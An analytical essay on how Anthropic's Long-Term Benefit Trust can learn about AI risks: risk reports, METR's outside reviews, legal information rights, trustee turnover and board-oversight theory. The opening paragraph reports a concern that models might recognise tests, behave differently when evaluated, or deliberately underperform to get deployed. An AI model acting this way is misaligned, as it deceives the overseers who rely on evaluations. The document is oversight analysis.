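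Anthropic acknowledges that its arguments may share a weakness, because models may recognize tests more often than it believes. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports the company's concern that such a model might behave differently during a test, or deliberately perform badly to improve its chances of being deployed. The same problem could have affected tests of earlier models, so two of the four arguments might fail together. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which may be useful criticism but is hardly independent.

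In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi wrote that he had expected little from these reports but found this one informative and sometimes alarming. He thought it reflected moderately well on Anthropic, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of the public version cannot check that, so outside reviewers are very important.

### What the outside reviewers found

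The reviewers came from METR, an independent organization that assesses AI risks. METR (2026) had first reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that year. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of the automated research section of the February risk report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how the model was being used. METR criticized the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Trustees who read the original report when it was finished would have seen the flawed survey summary without that later evidence.

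METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not alter their conclusions. That right was much broader than the policy allows in a full external review, where reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like.

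METR had far more access for its review of the automated research section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", whereas Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had.

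Under version 3.4, a model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI is improving at twice its previous rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already.

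This does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below the threshold, and the estimate is for October, not July. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, explaining that it would not count it as crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

The disagreement matters because Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "highly capable". If it agreed that a model had crossed the threshold, it would have to arrange a full outside review of any significantly redacted report on that model, and its two promises to delay could also apply. The trustees can get a review without Anthropic's agreement, but they cannot trigger the promises to delay.

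METR also published its findings late, almost 12 weeks after the risk report. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The trustees should have heard about these models in their regular briefings, possibly well before the public did.

The trustees were also entitled to read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public risk report and the internal feedback on the report. That feedback may be the most valuable to a trustee, because it could show which of Anthropic's own experts disagreed with the conclusions and why. But the policy gives the trustees no explicit right to an unredacted copy of METR's work or to the internal data behind it. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure from the published investigation,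 including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The trustees could ask for a private review of the same section, but the policy entitles reviewers only to the risk report and some answers to their questions.

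## Other ways the trust can learn about risks

Anthropic's staff write its risk reports and briefings, and largely decide when to send them. The trustees have other sources of information, which come from contracts, Delaware and California law, and promises Anthropic made in September 2026. They could use these sources to check the reports or learn what the reports leave out. The sources are most useful when they can give the trustees information that management would rather not send.

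### Notice before major transactions

Since 2023, Anthropic's charter has given the trust a right to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter as it stood in early October 2026 and gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 post from the AI Lab Watch project, reports that Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days' notice before any sale or transfer of stock that carried at least half of the vote. If Anthropic sent the notice on a Friday before a Monday holiday, the trustees would have about two working days. The post's author would have preferred a 2% threshold but did not know what downsides that would have for the company. A 2% threshold would have covered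 most large funding rounds, while the existing clause did not require Anthropic to tell the trustees if a buyer acquired 49% of the vote.

loops does not give a notice period for model transfers or define "sufficiently capable". The definition matters a great deal. If it depends on Anthropic's own evaluations, then the company decides whether it owes the trust a notice, much as it decides under its Responsible Scaling Policy whether a model is "highly capable". Neither example covers a decision to train a dangerous model, use it internally or release it to customers.

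A notice also doesn't let the trustees stop a transaction. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But loops reads the notice as giving the trust time to act through its directors, which is a weaker power. In early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so even if its three directors had voted together, the other three could have tied the vote. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest.

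Whether the notice right survived the listing is unconfirmed. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed. The summary of the Class T stock's rights on the cover of Anthropic's October prospectus doesn't mention notice, but it covers only votes and economic rights, so the omission is weak evidence that the right was removed.

Even if Anthropic kept the clause on share transfers unchanged, the listing made it less useful. Founder LLC now has 50.1% of the general vote, so all the Class A shares together fall just short of 50%, and only a deal involving the Class F share could reach that threshold. The listing would not have weakened the clause on model transfers, which is more closely connected to catastrophic risk because a company that hands over a model's weights may lose control of the safeguards around it.

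### The right to ask for information

A separate agreement with the company also lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose, Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023. This right is much broader than the one in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which entitles them to particular documents. A trustee who found a risk report unconvincing could ask for the raw test results, the drafts, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's published investigation of automated research. "Resources" might include staff time or money for an independent expert, though Morley and colleagues don't give examples.

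Anthropic may withhold information from the trust for certain purposes. Morley and colleagues give two examples: protecting confidential customer information, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the trust. The second is a demanding test, and Anthropic could hardly use it to avoid emailing an existing report. But there may be other, broader purposes. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly, Bilanz reported that the provisions governing the trust had not been disclosed, so outsiders could not check whether there were.

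The agreement's main weakness is that the trustees have to know what to ask for. They also can't learn about a problem that staff have missed, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Problems that a few employees know about but haven't reported to their managers are just as hard to find with a general question.

Trustees can learn what to ask partly through their advisory work, which Anthropic describes as covering both the benefits of AI and its risks. Trustees who give advice regularly will hear about problems in conversation, sometimes before anyone has written a report. People can be more candid in these conversations than in formal documents, but the trustees cannot require candor and have no record to check afterward.

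### What Class T directors can see and share

A director of a Delaware corporation can see far more of the company's information than a stockholder can. Delaware's corporation law lets directors examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. The Court of Chancery, which hears most of Delaware's corporate disputes, has called a director's access to information "essentially unfettered".

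*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) is a leading case on the limits of that access. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a member of its largest stockholder. The other directors had withheld documents from him about a recapitalization, including legal advice. The court held that a board generally cannot keep the company's legal advice from one of its members. It recognized three exceptions: when the director agreed to limits in advance, when the board openly forms a special committee with its own lawyers, and when the director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director can no longer expect to share the company's lawyers.

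None of these exceptions would normally apply to a Class T director who asked for a model's test results. The director could therefore get an unredacted risk report, or comments from employees who disagreed with it, without management's permission.

Passing this material to the trustees raises a separate legal problem, because directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. In *Kalisman*, the court wrote that when a director is understood to represent a stockholder, that stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III v. FairXchange* (2023) sets out the rule in more detail. A partner in a venture capital fund had served on FairXchange's board until shortly before the company's sale, and the fund later sought privileged documents from his time there. The court ruled for the fund. It said a director can share information with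 an investor if the investor has the right to designate the director, by contract or through its votes, or if the director also controls the investor or owes it fiduciary duties.

Nominating a director doesn't by itself give the nominator a right to the board's privileged material. In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), a director of the gene-sequencing company Illumina who had won his seat with the backing of Carl Icahn's funds gave them privileged board material, which they used in a lawsuit. The court struck that material from the complaint because the funds had too few votes to elect the director alone and because, although he worked for Icahn, he was not one of the funds' controllers or fiduciaries.

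The trust is much closer to the fund in *Hyde Park* than to Icahn, because it alone elects the Class T directors and it can remove them. A Class T director can therefore probably share board information with the trustees, as long as they keep it confidential and use it for the trust's purposes. This is somewhat uncertain because these cases concern investors in the company, and Anthropic might argue that its Class T directors are independent of the trust once elected. An agreement could also restrict sharing, and loops found that the charter referred to a non-public voting agreement that the trust had apparently joined.

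Anthropic's stock market listing shouldn't stop the trustees from getting information this way. News about a dangerous model could move the share price, and securities law limits who may receive such news early. But the trustees hold no equity, and the main federal rule against selective disclosure exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential.

The directors may still not share what they know. The court cases allow a director to share information, but they don't clearly establish that a stockholder can force an unwilling director to do so. A director may also fear that management will become less open if board papers routinely reach the trustees. The trust could respond by electing someone else, but it would first have to realize that the director was withholding information.

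Directors also depend on management more than their legal rights suggest. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board, and company staff prepare most of what any board reads. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 after concluding that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Those directors had broad access to the company's records and still did not trust what they were told. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust elected, is Anthropic's lead independent director, according to Reuters. He may be better placed to notice such a problem, because lead independent directors commonly run the board meetings held without management.

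### Inspecting records as a stockholder

The trust is a stockholder, so it can try to inspect some records without a director's help. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.

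The law doesn't set a minimum holding, so the trust's single share is enough to make a demand. The law also doesn't require the share to carry a claim on profits or a general vote. The trust used to have 1,000 Class T shares, which a September 2026 amendment combined into one, according to loops.

It is harder to say what counts as a proper purpose for the trust. Most stockholders who use section 220 want to value their shares or investigate possible wrongdoing. The trust has no financial interest to value. Its interest as a stockholder is in choosing directors, so its best argument would be that it needs the records to decide whether to keep the current ones. In *Pershing Square v. Ceridian* (2007), the Court of Chancery accepted that investigating a director's suitability can be a proper purpose, but refused the request. The stockholder must show a credible basis for thinking that the director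 may be unsuitable, so general curiosity about a model's risks would not be enough.

The trust would have a weaker argument if it planned to sue over Anthropic's neglect of its public purpose. Stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against that purpose only if they own at least 2% of its shares or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. The trust's one share is far below 2% and has no market price.

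Delaware amended section 220 in March 2025, making it less useful for discovering what happened inside a company. Stockholders can now generally inspect only a fixed list of records, including the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board or a committee in connection with action it took, recent annual financial statements, and directors' independence questionnaires. They must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must be specifically related to that purpose. The company can redact unrelated parts and require confidentiality.

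A risk report may not be on the list. The board normally receives it after the executives have approved it, so if the directors only read it, Anthropic could argue that it did not give them the report in connection with any board action. The trust would have a much stronger claim if the board had to approve the report because a marginal-risk argument played a major role. But the trust would also have to approve that report, so it should already have a copy.

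The minutes could be more valuable because they might show, for example, that the directors spent ten minutes on a 186-page report or that nobody asked about its weakest section. If Anthropic had no minutes, a court could order it to produce records that serve the same function. To obtain anything else, such as emails or raw test data, the trust would have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records were necessary and essential.

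Even a successful demand could take months if Anthropic contested it, so section 220 is of little use before a release. The trust might also have waived some inspection rights in its agreements with the company, although Delaware courts have required such waivers to be clear. The trustees would do better to use their contractual right to information first, since it doesn't require them to show a credible basis for suspicion or limit them to a set list of records. If Anthropic refused, they could then turn to section 220.

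The trust can also learn about risks from two kinds of disclosure that it doesn't have to request. A Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. As a listed company, Anthropic must also file regular reports and disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify. Unless someone told the trustees earlier, they would learn of the theft when the public did.

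### The board's safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee could inform the trustees more regularly than occasional demands for information would. Reuters reports that its members at the time of the October prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House. According to loops, the trust elected both. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell in announcing his appointment, so loops worked out by elimination that the trust had. Anthropic announced at the time that Narasimhan's appointment gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

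The committee therefore has no executives, and the trust can replace either member. The rule in *Hyde Park* probably lets both members share what they learn with the trustees. But a board committee answers to the board, which doesn't include the trustees. Unless Anthropic has given the committee a duty to report to the trust, the trustees learn of its findings only when a member passes them on or a trustee asks.

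Narasimhan's experience is relevant because drug company leaders have to judge safety evidence produced by their own scientists. However, an outside regulator checks that evidence before a new drug goes on sale. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. They may be good at noticing an evasive answer, but they will need technical help to find a flaw in an argument about misalignment. It would help if the committee could hire advisers who don't work for Anthropic's management.

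Delaware law gives directors a reason to take such a committee seriously. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice cream company Blue Bell. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process that required managers to pass those reports on. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors for failing to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risk. The case relied partly on minutes, obtained under section 220, that contained no sign the board had discussed the contamination.

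Catastrophic misuse of an AI model is at least as central to Anthropic's business as contamination was to Blue Bell's, so the directors have a personal reason to make sure they hear about serious safety problems. The case sets a low standard, though. Directors must make a good-faith effort to create a reporting system and must not ignore clear warnings, but courts do not hold them liable just because the system works badly. The duty also doesn't require them to inform the trust.

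### Reports from staff

Employees may know about a problem long before it appears in a risk report. Under version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously that the company might be breaking the policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation. A complaint about the officer's conduct could go to one or more directors. The officer would update the board, but not the trust, on substantial cases and overall trends.

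A weakness of this process is that the officer also approves Anthropic's assessments. An employee who thought an assessment was misleading would normally have to report it to someone who had approved it, unless the complaint counted as one about the officer's conduct.

Since January 2026, a California law has given some employees another way to bring concerns to the board. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large AI developers to have an internal process for anonymous reports from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can make a report if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must give the employee monthly updates and, at least once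 a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

This may be the trustees' best indirect source of bad news, because managers cannot lawfully keep such a disclosure from the Class T directors, who could then tell the trustees. But a warning sent just after a quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the board. By then, most models planned for early release would already be on the market.

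An employee could write to a trustee directly, but might be taking a risk. The California act protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. A trustee doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups. Other whistleblower laws might apply, and Anthropic could also choose to protect employees who contact trustees. Giving staff a confidential way to reach the trustees would be inexpensive and would remove one of the main ways the trust depends on management.

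### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. He also proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of their progress and that governments cooperate on it. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but take the other steps only with the rest of the industry.

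METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the automated research threshold shows what outsiders with good access can find, but METR published its findings late. Evaluators working permanently at Anthropic could notice such a disagreement earlier, perhaps before a release.

It remains unclear who will receive the evaluators' findings. If the evaluators report to the executives, the trustees will have to request the findings, much as they do other documents. If they report to the board or its safety committee, the Class T directors will see the findings and can probably share them with the trustees. Evaluators who could publish freely would inform the trustees and the public at the same time, but they would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. The trustees would gain most from a right to receive the findings in full and to speak with the evaluators without management present.

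On 29 September, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could presumably serve as the board committee. The accord is unlikely to give the trust a role, because none of the other five companies has such a trust, so the trustees would need to arrange their own access to the resulting information.

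After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required the financial auditors of listed companies to report directly to a committee of independent directors, which also hires them and sets their pay. This reduced managers' control over the people checking their accounts. If Anthropic's safety auditor worked for the safety and risk committee on similar terms, management would have much less control over what that committee learned. If executives chose the auditor and could edit the findings, the trustees should treat the audit as they would a report from the company itself.

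### How far each channel depends on management

| Channel | What it could tell the trustees | Who has to act | Does it depend on management's choice to send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice under the charter | That Anthropic plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model or a majority of shares | Anthropic | Partly. Notice was a duty before the listing, but the company may judge which models qualify. |
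| Requests under the trust's agreement with Anthropic | Anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose | The trustees ask, and Anthropic answers | Partly. Anthropic must generally answer, but can withhold some information. |
| Class T directors | Board papers and company records | A director asks for them and shares them | No, if the director knows what to ask for and is willing to share it. |
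| Inspection under section 220 | Minutes and materials behind board decisions | The trustees, and a court if Anthropic refuses | No, but the process is slow and covers few records. |
| Safety and risk committee | Safety problems that reach the board | A committee member | Partly. Managers prepare most of the material, but members can demand more. |
| Staff disclosures under California law | Employees' warnings about catastrophic risk | Anthropic informs the directors, and a director tells the trustees | No. Anthropic must inform the directors, though not the trustees. |
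| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders' findings about models and safeguards | The evaluators | Unclear. It depends on who receives the findings and who can edit them. |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whether internal controls work | The auditor and the board committee | Yes, for now, because the accord is voluntary. |

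## Who the trustees are and what they can evaluate

Most of these channels are useful only if a trustee asks for something or notices that an answer is incomplete, which takes time and some knowledge of how AI companies test their models. All four current trustees hold other positions, and the trust has not had an AI safety researcher since April 2024.

### The nine trustees

Nine people have served on the trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, introduced the first five. Kahn (2026) reports the most recent appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*.

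| Trustee | Background and main job while serving | Joined | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 | About December 2023 | Possible conflict of interest |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher; founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | By April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
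| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, later chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | June 2023 | Still serving | |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security; formerly at the National Security Council and State Department | June 2025 | Still serving | |
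| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice; president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; fellow at the Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science; member of JASON, which advises the US government on defense and technology | October 2026 | Still serving | |

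In July 2026, Anthropic was planning to appoint a fifth trustee, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asianet Newsable. Cuéllar left the next month, so Stubbs's appointment only brought the number of trustees back to four. Anthropic does not appear to have filled the fifth seat before the listing.

The trust has not had all five trustees since about December 2023. From September 2023 to November 2026, about 30% of its seat-months were vacant (57 of 190, counting five seats over 38 months). Two seats were empty from April 2024 to June 2025, which accounts for 28 of the vacant seat-months, and two were empty from January to July 2026, which accounts for 12. The other 17 come from shorter periods. The count goes by calendar month, so it could be off by a few.

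Some of the longest vacancies coincided with important decisions. The trust had only three members in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and again in February 2026, when the company dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. With two seats empty, the trust had fewer people to read the reports and question the company, although a careful search can take a long time and an empty seat may be better than a poor appointment.

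Turnover has also left the trustees with little experience in the role. Of the current trustees, only Shah was serving when Anthropic released Opus 4, and only he and Fontaine were serving when it published both of its 2026 risk reports. Trustees learn a lot from comparing a report with the previous one and remembering what the company told them at the time. Bernanke and Stubbs will need about a year before they can do that.

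### Terms, selection and pay

Trustees serve one-year terms but can serve several. Short terms make it easy for the trust to drop a trustee who contributes little, or one who asks awkward questions, since nobody has to give a reason for not renewing a term. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) announced only that they had "concluded their terms". Both praised the company's leaders, and there is no sign that anyone forced them to leave.

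The existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The 2023 announcement mentioned only a vote of the trustees, though the later wording may just describe the same rule more fully. Consultation could mean that the company comments on a shortlist, or that the trustees never choose anyone the executives dislike. In a statement Anthropic published with his appointment, Fontaine mentioned conversations with "the LTBT team" and with Dario and Daniela Amodei, executives he would help to oversee. A sensible candidate would want to meet them, but such meetings also let the executives form a view of the candidate.

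Financial Express reports from the prospectus that each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and that Shah receives another $25,000 as chair. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or on actions the company takes, and they may not buy or hold its shares. The directors they elect, however, can be paid in stock. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, directors who don't work for the company will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock.

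The ban on shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A fixed fee creates a smaller one, because a trustee who wants to keep receiving it needs the other trustees to renew their term, and Anthropic may have some influence over that decision. This conflict is probably weak for someone like Bernanke, who has many other ways to earn money.

Shah, who chairs the trust, will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic said it would give the fund 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at the listing valuation, mainly for donations to charity. The fund will have more to give away if the share price rises, and a delay to an important model could lower the price. Shah may therefore have a charitable reason to dislike delays, even though he has no personal financial one.

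### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

The rules on shares and pay apply to people while they are trustees, and a trustee can later take a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic announced the move, and nothing suggests that he held shares while he was a trustee.

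The timing is more troubling. In January, Anthropic wrote that Cuéllar planned to return to Stanford University in July to lead two programs. By August he had accepted a job at Anthropic instead, so he and the company probably discussed the job while he was still one of three or four trustees overseeing the company. Those discussions may have overlapped with Anthropic's revision of its threshold for automated AI research in July. Anthropic's announcement did not say when the discussions began, or whether Cuéllar stepped back from any of the trust's work during them.

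A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management, because the job can pay far more than a trustee's fee. The company did not give Cuéllar's pay in the announcement, but it pays other executives partly in stock. In February 2026, it granted chief financial officer Krishna Rao about 1.86 million stock units that depend on his staying at the company. At the offering price of $83, they would be worth about $155 million. Cuéllar may receive much less, but even 1% of that amount would be almost four times a trustee's annual fee.

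Cuéllar has spent his career in law and government, which makes him an obvious candidate for the job, and Anthropic could have chosen him for that reason without any favor from him. He is also the only one of the five departed trustees who went on to join the company. Matheny, the first to leave, gave up his seat to avoid a possible conflict of interest.

Still, the trust has to be independent even when a trustee's motives are unknown. The published rules do not include a waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company, and if the unpublished trust agreement has one, it did not prevent this move. In the United States, by comparison, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if a member of its audit team left to become that company's chief financial officer within the past year. A similar rule for trustees would place little burden on Anthropic. The trust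 could also require trustees to disclose any job discussions with the company as soon as they begin.

### Time, staff and budget

Anthropic's announcements do not include how many hours trustees work. Shah and Fontaine each run an organization and Stubbs is a professor, but their fee suggests Anthropic could reasonably ask for a lot of their time. A trustee who worked 20 hours a month would earn about $1,670 an hour, and one who worked 40 would earn more than $800.

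The trustees have said little in public about how they work. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with helping to build the trust from nothing and to appoint directors such as Reed Hastings and Jay Kreps. Fontaine called the trust a useful way to help Anthropic's leaders make critical decisions. Bernanke promised to contribute in any way he could. These remarks come from the company's own announcements, where people rarely discuss disagreements. None of the trustees described how often they meet, whether they had read a particular risk report, or what they do when they find one unconvincing. Bilanz's description of the trust as opaque is fair on these points.

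Trustees may also help with the company's work. Anthropic announced that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. He should learn more about the company this way than from reports alone, and he may meet staff who can tell him about problems. But it can be harder to judge a company critically after helping with its projects.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle to better oversight. Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. Even with every seat filled, the trustees' fees for that period would total about $1.5 million. The remaining $6.9 million could have paid for roughly 18 full-time researchers for those nine months, assuming that each costs $500,000 a year. The trust may have spent it on something else, such as lawyers for the listing, or kept it in reserve.

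It is unclear whether the trust has any staff. Fontaine's "LTBT team" could mean employees or the other trustees. The trustees could ask Anthropic to lend them staff, but those people would depend on the company for their careers. The trust would do better with a few researchers of its own, whom Anthropic could not dismiss or reward with stock.

### How much there is to read

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. It would take a trustee about 6 hours to skim at two minutes a page, 16 hours to read carefully at five minutes a page, or 31 hours to check its arguments against the evidence at ten minutes a page. A trustee who spent 10 hours a month on the trust would need more than six weeks to read it carefully, even with no other duties.

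A trustee who wanted to follow each new model would also read the system cards, in which Anthropic publishes its test results. In 2026, the company released at least five versions of Claude Opus, from 4.6 to 5.5, as well as its Mythos-class models. The estimate below therefore assumes six system cards, at a round 200 pages each, and two risk reports as long as the August one. That makes 1,572 pages a year. The last three columns show how much of a trustee's total working time the reading would take.

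| Time per page | Reading time per year | At 10 hours a month | At 20 hours a month | At 40 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 52 hours | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 131 hours | 109% | 55% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 262 hours | 218% | 109% | 55% |

A trustee with 10 hours a month could skim everything but not read it carefully. At 40 hours a month, a trustee could read everything carefully and still have plenty of time for meetings and choosing directors. The assumed length of system cards matters less than the trustee's available hours. Careful reading would take 106 hours a year if each card were 150 pages, and 156 hours if each were 250.

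The total would fall sharply if trustees read only what the Responsible Scaling Policy entitles them to receive. Two risk reports would take 31 hours of careful reading a year, which even a trustee with 10 hours a month could manage. But the estimate leaves out the internal comments on those reports, METR's reviews, briefings and any board papers that directors share.

The trustees could also divide the work. With four of them, each would have about 33 hours of careful reading a year, but only one trustee would read each document. A trust with staff could manage the yearly volume. Even at the slowest rate, a full-time analyst could check all 1,572 pages in less than seven weeks and tell the trustees which passages to read themselves.

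Short notice is harder to deal with. A 200-page system card takes about 17 hours to read carefully. If trustees received it three days before a release, they would have to set aside most of their other work to finish it and would have little time left to ask questions or call a director.

### The shift away from AI safety

The trust once had members who could have judged much of this material themselves. Christiano was a leading AI safety researcher, and METR began as a project within the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, described Christiano and Matheny as the trust's two AI safety experts. It noted that the trust had not replaced either of them by 31 May 2024, and said it would be concerning if people from other fields took their places.

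The more recently appointed trustees have come from national security, law, economics and physics. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revised prospectus still lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have, but none of the four current trustees has made a career in it. In October 2026, thezvi wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

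Anthropic argues that AI affects much more than technology. When it announced Fontaine's and Cuéllar's appointments, it pointed to AI's effects on global health and international security. Shah praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" and called these qualities the standard the trust looks for. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence even when it contradicted his field's prevailing view.

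Some of these skills apply directly to risk reports. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which depended on ruling out hidden errors in the measurements. A trustee needs the same habit of checking for hidden errors when reading Anthropic's four arguments about misalignment, because they could share a weakness. Bernanke can probably judge whether Anthropic has properly measured the speed-up in its research, since economists have long argued over how to measure productivity. Fontaine knows how governments might respond if someone stole a powerful model.

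A less specialized trust may also be more independent. AI safety is a small field where many leading people have worked together, and Christiano had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. In 2023, TheWrap linked him and Robinson to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and treats AI risk as a major cause. It described Anthropic's leaders as close to the movement too. Bernanke and Fontaine built their reputations outside AI safety, so they have less to lose if Anthropic's researchers disagree with them.

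The trustees can also get technical help by requesting an outside review or by hiring advisers, which the trust appears able to afford. Non-specialists can find some mistakes themselves. For example, any careful reader with the original survey answers could have noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Other problems are much harder for a non-specialist to see. To judge whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test, a trustee needs to know how such tests work and how models have defeated earlier ones. Hiring an expert helps, but the trustees still have to choose the expert, decide what to ask, and decide whom to believe when experts disagree, as Anthropic and METR did over automated research. Trustees who can't follow such a dispute will tend to trust the people they know best, who are likely to be Anthropic's executives.

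The trust could fill its empty seat with an AI safety researcher who has no ties to Anthropic. The researcher could tell the other trustees when an answer is evasive, which would let them contribute different kinds of judgment without being AI experts themselves. Company audit committees can rely on a financial expert in a similar way, and listed American companies must disclose whether theirs includes at least one. If the trust can't find a suitable researcher, a full-time technical adviser who works only for the trustees could do much of the same job.

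## Whether being informed gives control: theory and evidence from company boards

A technical adviser would help the trustees understand what Anthropic sends them, but understanding a decision would not necessarily give them control over it. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary companies, where directors have legal power over managers who are much better informed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines "formal authority" as the right to make a decision and "real authority" as effective control over it. Managers with no right to decide still have real authority if their superiors approve their proposals without knowing enough to judge them.

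### A model of who really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (such as a board) has formal authority, and an agent (such as a management team) suggests projects. At first, all the projects look alike to both, and some are so bad that neither would choose a project at random. Each then puts effort into finding out what the projects would bring, and learns either everything or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

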